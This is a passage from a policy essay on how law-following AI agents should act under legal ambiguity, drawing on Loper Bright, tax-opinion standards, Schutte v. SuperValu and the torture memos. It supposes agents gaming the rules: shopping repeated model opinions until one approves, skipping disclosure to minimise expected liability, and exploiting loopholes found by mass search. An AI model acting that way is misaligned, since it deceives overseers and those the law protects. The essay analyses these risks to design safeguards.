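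Losing in court doesn't prove that a lawyer started from the desired answer and worked backward. Judges often disagree in good faith, as they did about Perplexity's shopping assistant. But this office wrote down a best-view standard, gave good reasons for it and built a review process around it, and outsiders still argue about whether its opinions are advocacy, so telling an agent to find the best reading probably won't be enough either.

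In Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court also endorsed the idea that a statute has a best reading. For forty years, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, courts had accepted a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Court ended that practice, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that in interpreting statutes, "if it is not the best, it is not permissible."

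Loper Bright is about how judges review federal agencies, and it doesn't say how sure anyone must be before acting. It still matters to an AI agent. Before 2024, an agent that found a regulator's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute could often stop there, since a court would probably accept it. Now it has to ask whether the regulator is right. (Sometimes the best reading is that Congress left the decision to the regulator, and then the agent can stop there after all.)

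### From a statute to a decision

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) gives a deliberately simplified account of how a judge decides a case. The judge identifies the legal issues, starts with the rules in statutes or constitutions, and then studies earlier cases to see how courts have applied those rules. Often these steps lead to one answer. If precedent supports several rules equally well, the judge chooses among them by considering justice, policy or principle. An agent can follow roughly the same steps, listing the plausible readings and weighing each by text, precedent and purpose.

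Suppose an agent answers the phone for a heating company and plans to keep a word-for-word transcript of each call, but no audio. It starts each call by telling the customer that it is an AI assistant and takes notes. An invented state law forbids businesses to "record" a customer's call without consent. The agent finds three plausible readings of this law.

| Reading | What it means | What supports it | Probability | Transcript |
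|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Record" covers any lasting copy of the caller's words, and staying on the line isn't consent | Legislators wanted to stop companies from holding callers' exact words against them | 40% | Forbidden |
| B | "Record" means capturing sound | The law sits in a chapter on listening devices, and a trial court has held that shorthand notes are not a recording | 35% | Allowed |
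| C | "Record" covers transcripts, but a caller who hears the notice and keeps talking has consented | An appeals court accepted this kind of consent under a similar privacy law | 25% | Allowed |

The percentages are the agent's rough judgments, and how well models make such judgments is a separate problem. Even if they are exactly right, "follow the most plausible reading" is ambiguous. Reading A is the most plausible single reading, and it forbids the transcript. But the transcript is lawful under both B and C, so it is 60 percent likely to be lawful. The agent must therefore delete the transcript if the standard means following the most plausible single reading, but may keep it if the standard means doing what is more likely than not to be lawful.

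The agent could also arrive at a refusal by taking one issue at a time. "Record" probably covers transcripts, since it does on readings A and C, which have a combined probability of 65 percent. If it does, the caller probably hasn't consented, since reading A, on which consent is missing, accounts for 40 of those 65 points, or about 62 percent. Together these two conclusions forbid the transcript, but the chance that both are right is only 40 percent. Lawyers are trained to work through issues in order, and an agent that imitates them could easily make this mistake.

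Adding up the probabilities seems better than picking the most probable reading when an agent is deciding whether to act. A judge has to pick one reading because the opinion will guide later cases, but the agent only has to decide what to do with a transcript. Which reading is most probable also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If it had described B and C as a single reading, on which the statute doesn't reach this kind of transcript, that reading would have been the most probable, at 60 percent. Picking the most probable reading isn't reliably cautious either. If A allowed the transcript while B and C forbade it, an agent following A would do something that was 60 percent likely to be illegal, even though the standard is meant to produce law-abiding agents.

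One real advantage of the top-reading version is that the agent can explain itself. If a customer asks why the company kept a transcript, an agent that added up the probabilities has to say that either "record" means sound or the customer consented, and that it thinks neither explanation is likely to be right on its own. That answer is honest, but it is unsatisfying and harder for an auditor to check than a single argument.

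### Predicting a court

An agent can also look for the best reading by predicting how a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues find this approach attractive because it ties the agent's legal judgments to human institutions that already have the authority to settle disputes, including those where the law is indeterminate. They note that the prediction theory faces serious criticism as an account of what law is. One difficulty is that a judge on the highest court can't find the law by predicting her own vote. An agent could still use prediction as a practical tool even if the theory is wrong.

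Predicting how courts will rule works poorly for questions that courts are unlikely to hear. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a judge. The agent could still predict how a court would rule if it could hear the question, and the merits probability already assumes such a court. That works well for the heating company's transcripts, because courts have decided plenty of similar cases. It works less well for a president's power to withhold documents from Congress, where there may be few rulings to learn from. The prediction would then be little more than the agent's own opinion.

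The agent also has to ignore some facts that would make its predictions more accurate. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let it consider that it could bribe or intimidate a judge, illegally hide evidence, commit perjury or talk the president into a pardon. These tactics could change the outcome of a case without making the conduct legal. American judges already make predictions under a similar restriction. When a federal court has to apply state law and the state's cases are inconclusive, it makes an "Erie guess" about what the state's highest court would hold. The legal scholar Stephen Sachs has remarked that it would be clearly improper to base that guess on the swing justice being easy to bribe.

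A judge's sincere but unusual views are harder to rule out. Suppose the only judge in the heating company's county sincerely believes that "record" means sound, and few other judges agree. A bad man would predict her ruling. The Erie comparison suggests that a law-following agent should instead predict how the highest court that might plausibly take the case would rule. The two approaches can lead to different actions. In spring 2026, another company's shopping agent might have stayed away from Amazon because a district court had just sided against Perplexity. If it had instead tried to predict how the Ninth Circuit would rule, it might have gone ahead, and in August it would have turned out to be right.

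### Strange readings, ties and near-ties

An agent that reasons for itself may reach conclusions that almost no lawyer shares, as O'Keefe and colleagues fear. It might decide that some federal agency has been unconstitutional since the 1930s and stop filing the forms that the agency requires. Court prediction mostly avoids this problem, because courts rarely adopt radical theories. Giving heavy weight to precedent, as Barron's memo requires, also helps. The memo says the office should not lightly depart from its past decisions. A developer could add a rule that an agent may not treat a statute as void unless a court has done so.

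That rule would have mattered in the dispute over presidential records, but it would also have created a conflict. Suppose an agent managed White House email in late April 2026 and someone told it to delete old messages. The agent's best reading might be that the Records Act was valid, but the president's lawyers had already concluded that it wasn't, and no judge had yet ruled. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law requiring government agents to refuse in such cases would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They don't answer the question, but anyone designing a government agent would probably have to.

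Another objection is that sometimes there is no best reading. Justice Elena Kagan argued in her Loper Bright dissent that the usual tools of interpretation sometimes fail to produce an answer. In Caputo's account, a judge then turns to values. But a judge has legal authority to make that choice and an AI agent doesn't, so an agent that turned to its own values would be making law for whoever it dealt with.

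A default rule would be better, and it should probably differ between private and public agents. Private people may generally do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and American courts traditionally read criminal statutes in the defendant's favor when an ambiguity persists. If no law governs the heating company's transcripts, the agent may keep them. But O'Keefe and colleagues describe it as a basic premise of American constitutionalism that government officials act legitimately only within powers that the people have granted them through law. A government agent that can't find such a power should therefore stop. *AI 2027*, a forecast they quote, suggests a similar default for military AI systems in an ambiguous constitutional crisis. The systems could follow their best interpretation of the law, or stay out of the crisis and leave it to human soldiers.

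Near-ties are much more common than true ties. If an agent thinks an action is 51 percent likely to be lawful, best-reading compliance lets it go ahead as if it were certain. If it takes a thousand such actions, it should expect to break the law about 490 times. A defender can reply that courts do the same thing. A five-to-four decision is as binding as a unanimous one, and a civil plaintiff who proves a case by the narrowest margin collects full damages. But courts treat their close calls as final because they have to end disputes. An agent's judgment doesn't end a dispute, and the agent often has other options, such as asking the customer for explicit consent to the transcript.

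So the sensible fix is for the agent not to rely on its own reading when its estimate is close to 50 percent. If its estimates are typically off by ten points, it could treat anything between 40 and 60 percent as unresolved and look for a clearly lawful alternative or ask a human. This takes some time, but it keeps small errors in its estimates from determining what the agent does.

### The same threshold for parking and prisons

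Best-reading compliance also ignores how much is at stake. Suppose that leaving a delivery van in a loading zone and stopping a prisoner's medicine each have a 45 percent chance of being illegal. The standard allows both, because each is more likely legal than not. Few people would accept that. An agent that minimizes liability would at least take into account that courts punish illegally stopping the medicine far more severely, provided someone can be held liable.

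The obvious reply is to require more confidence that an action is lawful when a violation would be more serious. An agent might tolerate a 50 percent chance of a parking violation but only a 1 percent chance of unlawfully endangering someone's health. The chance of getting caught still plays no part in the decision, because the threshold depends on the harm that the law aims to prevent. Kolt and colleagues list the required level of assurance among the choices designers must make, with options ranging from probabilities to formal guarantees.

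This seems right, but the agent is then no longer just following the best reading, since it will refuse some actions it thinks are probably lawful. Refusing also isn't always the cautious choice. A pharmacy's agent that refuses to release an emergency drug because of a 5 percent legal doubt could also hurt someone. Professional standards, by contrast, are sometimes more permissive than the best reading, and let a client act on a reasonable position that isn't the best one.

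### Whose method, and how many readers

Lawyers who agree on the facts can still disagree about which reading is best because they use different interpretive methods. Textualists give priority to the ordinary meaning of a law's words, while purposivists read the words in light of what the law was meant to achieve. In the transcript example, a textualist might prefer reading B because the law is in a chapter on listening devices. A purposivist would probably prefer A because a transcript preserves a caller's exact words just as well as a tape does. Kolt and colleagues treat the choice of interpretive method as another design decision and don't recommend one.

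Letting developers choose the interpretive method would weaken one of the main arguments for having agents follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to values chosen by AI companies largely because the law comes from legitimate public institutions. A company that picks the method regains some of the power that following the law was supposed to take away, and few of its customers would notice. It would be better for the agent to read each law as the relevant courts do. For example, it should give legislative history as much or as little weight as a state's courts give it. Some disagreement would remain, since judges on the same court also use different methods, but the choice of method would depend on the legal system rather than on a developer's preferences.

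A related worry is that most agents may run on a handful of underlying models, as Kolt expects. This could produce a "legal monoculture" in which one model's quirks show up in many agents' decisions. Suppose a thousand businesses each ask a different lawyer about the recording law, and each lawyer independently has a 60 percent chance of getting it right. About 400 of the businesses will get bad advice. If they all get the same answer from one model that also has a 60 percent chance of being right, the expected number of mistakes is still 400, but the actual number will be either zero or a thousand.

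That has some advantages. The law is supposed to treat like cases alike, and a thousand businesses following the same rule comes closer to that than each following whichever lawyer it happened to hire. A shared mistake is also easy to correct once someone finds it, but it may be harder to find. When lawyers disagree, some clients go ahead, somebody sues, and a court settles the question. If every agent declines to keep transcripts, no court will get the chance to say that keeping them was legal. The agents' shared reading becomes the law in practice, though no legislature or court adopted it. Barron's second reviewer wouldn't help much if the reviewer were another copy of the same model.

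Court prediction might concentrate power in individual judges. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge whose ruling changes the behavior of every law-following agent in the country. Even an honest judge's unusual views would then have enormous effects, and people would have strong reasons to pressure the judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law governing these agents to panels of district judges chosen at random from around the country, which they compare to the three-judge panels Congress created for certain election cases. An agent could also reduce the problem by giving a lone trial court's ruling only modest weight outside the area where it applies.

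### "Maximum profit legally"

Bruce Schneier's profit-seeking AI is a harder test for this standard than it first appears. Kolt hopes that an agent with the internal point of view would respect the law's spirit. Conversely, the legal scholar Albert Alschuler, whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, argues that the bad man's outlook encourages people to see nothing wrong with exploiting loopholes.

An agent that followed the best reading of the law would avoid some of what Schneier fears. It couldn't prefer a scheme on the grounds that regulators would never detect it, or rely on a clever argument that it expected to lose. Courts consider a statute's purpose when they interpret it, so some apparent loopholes disappear on the best reading. American tax law, for example, disregards many transactions that have no business purpose apart from saving tax. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI designers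 could adapt professional rules against frivolous claims and the old judicial practice of rejecting absurd interpretations.

But a real loophole still exists under the best reading of the law. Courts are often unwilling to extend a statute, especially a criminal one, to conduct that its words don't cover, even when legislators would obviously have banned the conduct if they had thought of it. The internal point of view, as Shapiro describes it, doesn't rule out using the gap either. A taxpayer who claims every deduction the law allows is guiding her conduct by the rules, even if she doesn't care about their spirit. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system looking for loopholes wouldn't necessarily differ much from lawyers who do the same for their clients.

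An AI agent can examine far more schemes than a person can. Suppose it considers 10,000 ways to make money, of which 9,000 are lawful and 1,000 are not, and it mistakes only 2 percent of the unlawful schemes for lawful ones. Twenty unlawful schemes then get through, out of about 9,000. The agent ranks these by profit, and unlawful schemes are often unusually profitable because the law keeps honest competitors out, so several of the twenty could easily end up at the top of the list. Searching for the most profitable scheme therefore tends to pick out those the agent has wrongly judged lawful, and the more schemes it examines, the less reliable its judgment about the top one becomes.

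A wider safety margin for schemes the agent found by searching would reduce this problem, as would a second review by a different model. Neither would close a real gap in the law; the agent would have to tell somebody about it. Kolt and colleagues suggest using legally aligned AI systems to find and patch loopholes in existing law, much as security testers look for holes in software. A developer could also forbid an agent to use any scheme it can't explain to a human, which would address Schneier's fear of tricks that people never notice. Both ideas seem worth trying, but a developer would have to add them separately, because best-reading compliance rules out a scheme only if it is probably illegal.

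## The case for good-faith standards from the professions

Lawyers and tax advisers regularly work where the law is unclear, and their professional rules sometimes let a client act on a legal position that will probably lose. The position must have a certain amount of legal support. Depending on the rule, the adviser may also have to believe in the position, look into the facts, or make sure the government is told about the position.

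American tax practice has the most detailed version of this approach. A taxpayer must file a return every year even when the law is unclear, and usually can't get a court to rule first. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits only a small share of returns. An AI agent will often be in a similar position, since it must act on its own reading of the law and probably nobody will check that reading.

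### How sure a tax adviser has to be

Tax advisers rate legal positions with a few stock phrases, each standing for a rough chance that the position would win if the IRS challenged it. The merits probability is the chance that the position would lose, so a position with a 40 percent chance of winning has a merits probability of 60 percent. Tax lawyers dislike putting numbers on the phrases, but Rothman (2011), in *Tax Opinion Practice*, guesses at the numbers experienced tax lawyers would give on average if forced to answer.

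| Phrase | Chance of winning (Rothman's estimate) | Source of the phrase | Official number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | 90–95% or more | Custom | None |
| Should | 70–75% | Custom | None |
| More likely than not | More than 50% | Federal tax law | More than 50% |
| Substantial authority | 35–40% | Federal tax law | None |
| Realistic possibility of success | About 33% | Professional ethics | Formerly one in three |
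| Reasonable basis | 20–30% | Federal tax law | None |
| Not frivolous | No estimate | Court and Treasury rules | None |

Only "more likely than not" has an official percentage today. The Treasury regulation in eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax* defines it as a greater than 50 percent likelihood that the position will be upheld. "Substantial authority" and "reasonable basis" are official terms, but practitioners supply the percentages. The Treasury once defined a "realistic possibility" as about one chance in three and later dropped the phrase from its rules. Accountants' professional standards still use the phrase where the tax authority sets no standard of its own, as The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions* explains.

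Custom also varies among advisers. Wood LLP's *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion* puts "reasonable basis" at about one chance in three, higher than Rothman's figure, and "should" at 60 percent or more, lower than Rothman's. A developer who told an AI agent to act only on "should"-level positions would have to define that level, and two good tax lawyers might define it differently.

The official terms at least come with a method for applying them. A position has substantial authority when the authorities supporting it carry substantial weight relative to those against it. Statutes, regulations, court cases and congressional committee reports count as authorities. Treatises, articles and the opinions of tax professionals do not, although the cases and statutes they rely on do. A private ruling that the IRS gave to another taxpayer more than ten years ago generally gets very little weight. Even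 without a case or ruling on point, a position can have substantial authority if it rests on a well-reasoned reading of the statute.

An AI agent could follow most of this outside tax law too. Under such a rule, it couldn't strengthen a weak position by getting another model to agree, because that model's conclusion wouldn't be an authority either. It also wouldn't have to pretend that every statute has one best reading, since two opposite positions can both have substantial authority.

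A "reasonable basis" is a less demanding standard, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) still describes it as "a relatively high standard of tax reporting", which a merely arguable position fails to meet. If Rothman's percentages are right, a position can meet this standard with only a one-in-four chance of succeeding.

Even a "more likely than not" standard is hard to apply when a court could read the law in more than two ways. Rothman imagines a transaction with three possible classifications, which have probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 percent, so none is more likely than not to be correct. For a short time after 2007, a tax preparer could face a penalty for choosing any of the three without disclosing the choice to the IRS. Congress then retroactively restored a lower standard. Some practitioners would add the probability of the chosen outcome to that of every outcome better for the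 taxpayer, but Rothman objects that it is often unclear which outcomes are better. This objection mostly doesn't apply to an agent deciding whether to act, because each reading of the law either allows the action or forbids it.

Tax lawyers also disagree about what to do when the arguments on each side are almost equally strong. Some think that either a position or its opposite must be more likely than not, so a competent adviser can always endorse one of them. Others think an adviser sometimes has to say "I just don't know," and Rothman leans toward this view. A well-designed agent should also be able to say that it doesn't know.

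### Disclosure and the audit lottery

Suppose a freelancer's return shows $50,000 of tax. A court later rejects one of her deductions and finds that she should have reported $80,000. She owes the missing $30,000, plus interest, however strong her position was. The standards determine whether she also owes a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall, or $6,000. She avoids the penalty if she had substantial authority for the deduction, or if she had a reasonable basis for it and disclosed the position on a form attached to her return.

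So the weaker a taxpayer's position is, the more she has to tell the government about it. Disclosure doesn't help if she failed to keep proper records or if the position involves a tax shelter, which the regulation defines as an arrangement whose principal purpose is to avoid or evade income tax. Disclosure used to excuse any position that wasn't frivolous, but Congress raised the minimum standard to a reasonable basis in 1993, according to the Federal Register (1995).

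Similar rules apply to whoever prepares the return. A preparer generally needs substantial authority for a position, or a reasonable basis if the return discloses it. For tax shelters and certain other transactions that taxpayers must report, the preparer must reasonably believe that the position is more likely than not correct, even if the return discloses it. A preparer who falls short can owe the greater of $1,000 or half the income from the job, according to The Tax Adviser. Requiring more confidence where more abuse is expected partly solves a problem with best-reading compliance, which applies the same threshold to a parking violation and to a prisoner's medicine.

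Neither the taxpayer nor the adviser may consider the chance of escaping an audit when judging a tax position. Under the substantial-authority regulation, that chance is "not relevant" to whether a position meets the standard. Treasury Circular 230 governs the people who represent taxpayers before the IRS. When they give written advice, section 10.37 (eCFR text, August 2026) forbids them to consider the possibility that the IRS will not audit a return or will not raise a particular matter.

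Section 10.37 now bars tax advisers from considering the possibility of escaping an audit, but not the possibility of a settlement. Congress went further for transactions that taxpayers must report because of their potential for tax avoidance. To avoid a penalty on such a transaction under Section 6664 of the tax code, taxpayers must base their belief solely on the chances of success on the merits, not on the possibility of escaping an audit or reaching a settlement.

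Advisers can still discuss consequences. Circular 230 requires them to tell clients about penalties that are reasonably likely to apply and about any chance to avoid them by disclosure. But the size of the penalty and the odds of an audit don't make a weak legal position stronger.

The bar adopted a stricter standard for tax advice partly because lawyers had exploited low audit rates. From 1965, the American Bar Association (ABA) let lawyers advise clients to take positions that had a reasonable basis. In a 1985 ethics opinion that Rothman quotes, the ABA complained that many lawyers read this as allowing "any colorable claim", which let clients take weak positions and hope to avoid an audit. It replaced the phrase with "realistic possibility of success". The official definition of a reasonable basis is now stricter than the one those lawyers used.

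Disclosure also has a weakness, because a taxpayer who cares only about money will usually skip it. Suppose the freelancer's deduction had a 25 percent chance of winning, and the chance of an audit was 1 percent without disclosure and 30 percent with it. If she says nothing, her expected bill for the extra tax and penalty is 0.01 × 0.75 × $36,000, or $270. If she discloses, it is 0.30 × 0.75 × $30,000, or $6,750. Disclosure removes a penalty with an expected cost of $45 but raises her total expected bill by $6,480. An AI agent that minimized expected liability would make the same calculation and keep quiet. The agent therefore has to disclose because the standard requires it, since the penalty alone won't make disclosure worthwhile.

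### What lawyers may help a client do

Most American states base their rules for lawyers on the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which give lawyers considerable discretion when the law is unclear. Rule 1.2(d) forbids lawyers from advising or assisting conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent. They may still discuss the legal consequences of a plan and help a client make a good-faith effort to determine what the law means.

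An agent that copied only this rule would have a lot of freedom. The rule applies only to what a lawyer "knows", and a lawyer who thinks a plan is 70 percent likely to be a crime may not know that it is one. The rule also leaves out unlawful conduct that is neither criminal nor fraudulent, such as an ordinary breach of contract. The ABA's ethics committee addressed the knowledge requirement in 2020. It advised that a lawyer who sees a high probability that a client is seeking help with a crime or fraud must ask questions, because deliberately not finding out can amount to knowledge.

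Rule 3.1 concerns litigation, where the threshold is lower still. A lawyer may make any argument that has a non-frivolous basis in law and fact, including a good-faith argument for changing the law. This works tolerably well because the other side has a lawyer too, and a judge decides who is right. When an AI agent deletes a customer's records based on an argument that barely meets this threshold, no opposing lawyer or judge tests the argument first. So an agent could reasonably draft a long-shot argument for a court while refusing to act on the same argument itself.

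Rule 2.1 requires lawyers to exercise independent professional judgment and give candid advice, and it allows them to raise moral, economic, social and political considerations as well as legal ones. The statement "There is authority for this" can be true and still mislead a client. For an AI agent, candor would at least mean telling the principal when it thinks a plan is probably unlawful, even if the standard permits the plan.

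There is a case for treating AI systems somewhat like these professionals. Lawfare reports that participants in the Cambridge workshop overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional tests for imposing fiduciary duties, which include the duty of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. But a lawyer usually gives advice and waits for the client to decide, while an AI agent may find a legal theory, approve it and act on it within seconds. The professional rules are based on the assumption that someone else has time to object, so an agent's designers would have to add a pause before doubtful actions.

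### What a reasonable company could think and what this one thought

"Good faith" might mean that a reasonable person could have held a legal position, or that the person who acted really did hold it. Two Supreme Court cases show how much this difference matters.

Safeco Insurance Co. v. Burr (2007) concerned a law that requires insurers to notify customers when they take an "adverse action", such as increasing a charge, because of a credit report. Safeco thought a company can't increase a price it has never charged, so it didn't notify new customers to whom it offered worse rates. The Court disagreed and held that the law could cover a customer's first rate. But the customers who sued needed to show a willful violation, which includes a reckless one, and the Court held that Safeco's mistake wasn't reckless. Its reading had some foundation in the text, and no appeals court or authoritative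 agency guidance had rejected it. In a footnote, the Court added that the company's subjective intent didn't matter if its reading was reasonable in this way.

Many defendants took the decision to mean that they could escape liability if a lawyer found a reasonable interpretation after the fact. United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu (2023) tested that idea under the False Claims Act, which penalizes people who knowingly submit false bills to the government. Government health programs would pay pharmacies no more than a drug's "usual and customary" price. SuperValu and Safeway sold many drugs at steep discounts but reported their higher list prices. For example, Safeway charged nearly all its cash customers $10 for a 90-day supply of a popular cholesterol drug but reported prices above $80.

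A lower court ruled for the pharmacies because a reasonable company could have thought that "usual and customary" meant the list price. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. There was evidence that the companies had believed their discounted prices were the usual ones and had tried to keep the discounts quiet. The Court held that a defendant is judged under this statute by what it thought when it submitted the claim, and that an interpretation its lawyers came up with later can't change that. Justice Clarence Thomas compared the pharmacies to a driver who passes a sign that requires "reasonable" speeds. If a police officer has told the driver that anything over 50 miles per hour is unreasonable, the driver can't use the sign's vagueness as an excuse for going faster.

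Schutte didn't overrule Safeco, since the two cases involved different statutes, but the approach in Schutte is much better for AI agents. A capable model can find a respectable argument for almost anything, so a rule that requires only that such an argument exist would rarely stop it. Under Schutte, what matters is whether the agent relied on the argument when it acted. This is essentially the distinction that worries O'Keefe and colleagues, between a good-faith effort to follow the law and a rationalization.

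It is less clear what it means for an agent to believe something. Lawfare's proceedings distinguish realists, who look for an actual inner state, from interpretivists, who attribute whatever belief best explains and predicts behavior. Workshop participants split evenly between the two for humans, but most favored some version of interpretivism for AI systems. On that view, an agent that accepts an argument when it helps the principal and rejects it when it hurts the principal doesn't sincerely believe the argument, whatever the agent writes in its reasoning.

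A court's test of sincerity also isn't enough, because an agent might sincerely believe that paying taxes is optional. Tax law avoids this problem by making substantial authority an objective test, which a taxpayer's belief alone can't satisfy. A good-faith standard for agents should probably combine that test with the one in Schutte, so that an agent needs real legal support for its position and must sincerely believe it has that support.

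### Government lawyers who depart from the best view

The Office of Legal Counsel's norm is to give the best view of the law. Robert Bauer, a former White House counsel under Barack Obama, questioned that norm in "The National Security Lawyer, in Crisis" (2018), arguing that when the president faces a national security crisis, government lawyers may sometimes support action on a reasonable legal position that isn't the best one.

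Franklin Roosevelt's 1940 deal with Britain shows the attraction of this idea. Britain was fighting Germany almost alone, and Roosevelt wanted to trade it fifty old destroyers for the use of naval bases. A 1917 statute restricted sending warships to a country at war. Attorney General Robert Jackson read the statute as covering only ships built to be sent to such a country, not these old ones. Prominent legal scholars thought he was wrong. Roosevelt sent Jackson's opinion to Congress when he announced the deal, so everybody could see and attack the argument.

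If lawyers must follow the best view of the law in such a case, one who thinks the country is in danger will be tempted to declare that the convenient reading is the best one. If the rules allow the lawyer to say "this is reasonable, but I think the other side has the better argument," the president at least gets an honest account of the risk, and the next lawyer to face the question doesn't inherit a distorted precedent.

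Bauer had taken part in such a dispute in 2011, when American forces joined an air campaign in Libya. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to end unauthorized "hostilities" after 60 days. The acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel and the Pentagon's top lawyer thought the operation counted as hostilities. Bauer and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, thought it was too limited to count, and Obama sided with them. Koh then defended the position before a Senate committee. Critics saw the episode as proof that a president who can choose among reasonable positions will choose the one that lets him do what he wants.

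That criticism is fair, and it is stronger when the lawyer is an AI agent. Bauer's argument is about emergencies, and it assumes that an official takes responsibility for the choice. An agent shouldn't get to decide that it is in an emergency. At most, the argument supports an agent that tells an accountable human, "this position is reasonable, but I think it is probably wrong," and then waits for a decision. Even then, the agent should refuse some orders. For example, a one-in-three chance of being right isn't nearly enough to justify withholding a prisoner's medicine.

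### When a threshold becomes a license

The trouble with any threshold is that a client can decide what to do, pay a willing adviser to write that the plan meets the threshold, and then cite that opinion as protection.

The Justice Department's interrogation memos are the most notorious example. In August 2002 Jay Bybee, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, signed a memo on the federal law against torture that his deputy John Yoo had largely written. They argued that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. They took this language partly from a statute on health benefits, where it helped define a medical emergency. They also argued that the ban might be unconstitutional if it interfered with interrogations the president had ordered in wartime. They didn't discuss the Supreme Court's 1952 steel-seizure decision, the leading case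 on when a president may defy Congress. Bybee signed a second memo the same day that approved specific techniques for the Central Intelligence Agency, including waterboarding.

The office withdrew the general memo in 2004. Five years later, the Justice Department's ethics office concluded that Yoo had intentionally, and Bybee recklessly, violated the duty to give independent and candid legal advice. In January 2010 David Margolis, a senior career official, overruled those findings. He thought both men had shown poor judgment, but that the ethics office hadn't identified a clear enough standard to justify a finding of misconduct. He also thought Yoo's views of presidential power were extreme but sincere. By then, Attorney General Eric Holder had announced that the department wouldn't prosecute interrogators who had relied on the legal advice in good faith, so the memos protected them even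 though the government no longer defended the memos' legal reasoning.

The office was supposed to give its best view, and the general memo would have failed most reasonable-position standards too, so low thresholds weren't the only problem. The case therefore gives little support to best-reading compliance. Both standards are easy to abuse if all anyone requires is a signed opinion.

The same thing happened on a commercial scale with tax shelters. In the late 1990s the accounting firm KPMG sold shelters to wealthy clients, together with opinions that the tax benefits were more likely than not to survive a challenge, which is a fairly high standard. Yet when one partner reviewed a shelter that the IRS was plainly going to attack, he reduced the decision to whether the opinion had enough limiting "bells and whistles" and whether the fees would cover the risk of a lawsuit. In an internal memo,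 a KPMG partner argued against registering a shelter with the IRS because an average sale brought in $360,000 and the maximum penalty was $31,000. In 2005 the firm admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million.

An AI agent could produce bad opinions much more cheaply than KPMG did. Suppose a position is too weak to meet the standard, but a model asked to assess it wrongly approves it 20 percent of the time. If the agent asks ten times, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The agent can keep one approval and discard the other answers. Human clients also shop around for opinions, but they have to pay for each one, and some of the lawyers who said no will remember it.

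### Belief, process and disclosure together

The best reply is to require sincere belief, a proper process and disclosure together, because each is too easy to satisfy alone. If Margolis was right about Yoo, the interrogation memos would have passed a test of sincerity. They would have done badly on process, since they left out the leading case against them, and on disclosure, since the government kept them secret. KPMG had reviewers and long written opinions, so it might have passed a superficial test of process. It would have failed on disclosure, and also on belief, at least where partners doubted the shelters they were selling.

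Congress already combines some of these conditions. Under the statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, a taxpayer who wants to avoid the special penalty on a reportable transaction must disclose the relevant facts, have substantial authority for the tax treatment, and reasonably believe that it is more likely than not correct. The statute also excludes some opinions from conflicted advisers, such as those who helped sell the transaction. A comparable rule for AI would bar an agent from relying on a legal opinion from a system whose job is to close the sale.

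Circular 230 describes a proper process in fairly usable terms. An adviser must make reasonable efforts to find the relevant facts, rely only on reasonable assumptions, and apply the law to the facts. The adviser may generally believe what a client says, but must ask questions if the information looks wrong or incomplete. An agent could do all of this and also record every opinion it asked for, including the unfavorable ones.

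Disclosure is the hardest condition to carry over from tax. A taxpayer with a weak position can attach a form to a return that already goes to the IRS, but most areas of law have no such form. An agent that tells only its principal has given useful advice, but the principal may have little reason to object. Telling the person affected would often work better. If a heating company isn't sure whether the law lets it keep transcripts of phone calls, its agent can mention the transcript at the start of each call. Sometimes a regulator would be the right recipient, but some regulators would not know how to handle large numbers of precautionary notices from AI agents.

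Confidentiality also limits disclosure. Lawyers normally can't reveal a client's affairs without consent, and businesses will expect similar discretion from their AI agents. Rothman describes a partial solution from tax practice. An adviser who didn't sign the return can't force the client to disclose a position, but can avoid a penalty by advising disclosure and keeping a record of that advice. An AI agent could go further and decline to carry out a doubtful action unless the principal agrees to disclose it.

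Even when all three conditions are met, a standard from tax law should be applied carefully in other areas. A freelancer who loses in court pays what she owed plus interest, which leaves the government roughly where it should have been, but a prisoner who loses his eyesight can't get it back. A 40 percent chance of being right is tolerable when mistakes are easy to reverse and the other side knows about the position, but it is much too low when neither is true.

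### Reasonable compared with whom?

The word "reasonable" also appears throughout the law as a standard for conduct. A driver must take reasonable care, and so must a shop that mops its floor. Whether someone acted reasonably is a different question from whether a legal position is reasonable. Experts judge a legal position by weighing authorities, while ordinary jurors often decide whether someone was careless. An agent in a gray area may need to answer both questions.

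Yonathan Arbel's *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025), which Lawfare's proceedings summarize, compares how models and people judge reasonableness. Suppose a shop skips a $50 floor mat that would have prevented $2,000 of expected injuries. Most scholars think the mat's cost and benefit should matter most. Earlier research found that people asked to decide such cases give much more weight to whether other shops use mats. Arbel found that language models share this bias. In other tests, the models often but not always matched human judgments, and the results could depend on the model.

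That is encouraging for predicting a jury but less so as a guide to conduct, because an agent that measures care by common practice may excuse a bad habit that everyone shares. If a few models run most of the agents in an industry, their behavior will largely determine what is common, and they could end up setting the standard by which people judge them.

Mihailis Diamantis argues that the human baseline is too low, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. He proposes treating an AI as unreasonable if it causes injuries more often than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. This standard would get stricter as safer machines took over more of the work. Suppose humans make 80 million deliveries and injure 160 people, while AI systems make 20 million and injure 20. The combined rate is 1.8 injuries per million deliveries, so a robot with a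 rate of 1.5 passes. If AI systems later make 80 million deliveries and humans make 20 million, each at the same injury rate as before, the combined rate falls to 1.2 and the same robot fails.

Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, whose work the proceedings also discuss, would consider the developer's conduct as well as the AI's. The more reasonably the AI behaved, the less care the law would require of its developer. This gives developers a reason to build careful agents, though it might also excuse a careless developer whose agent happened to behave well.

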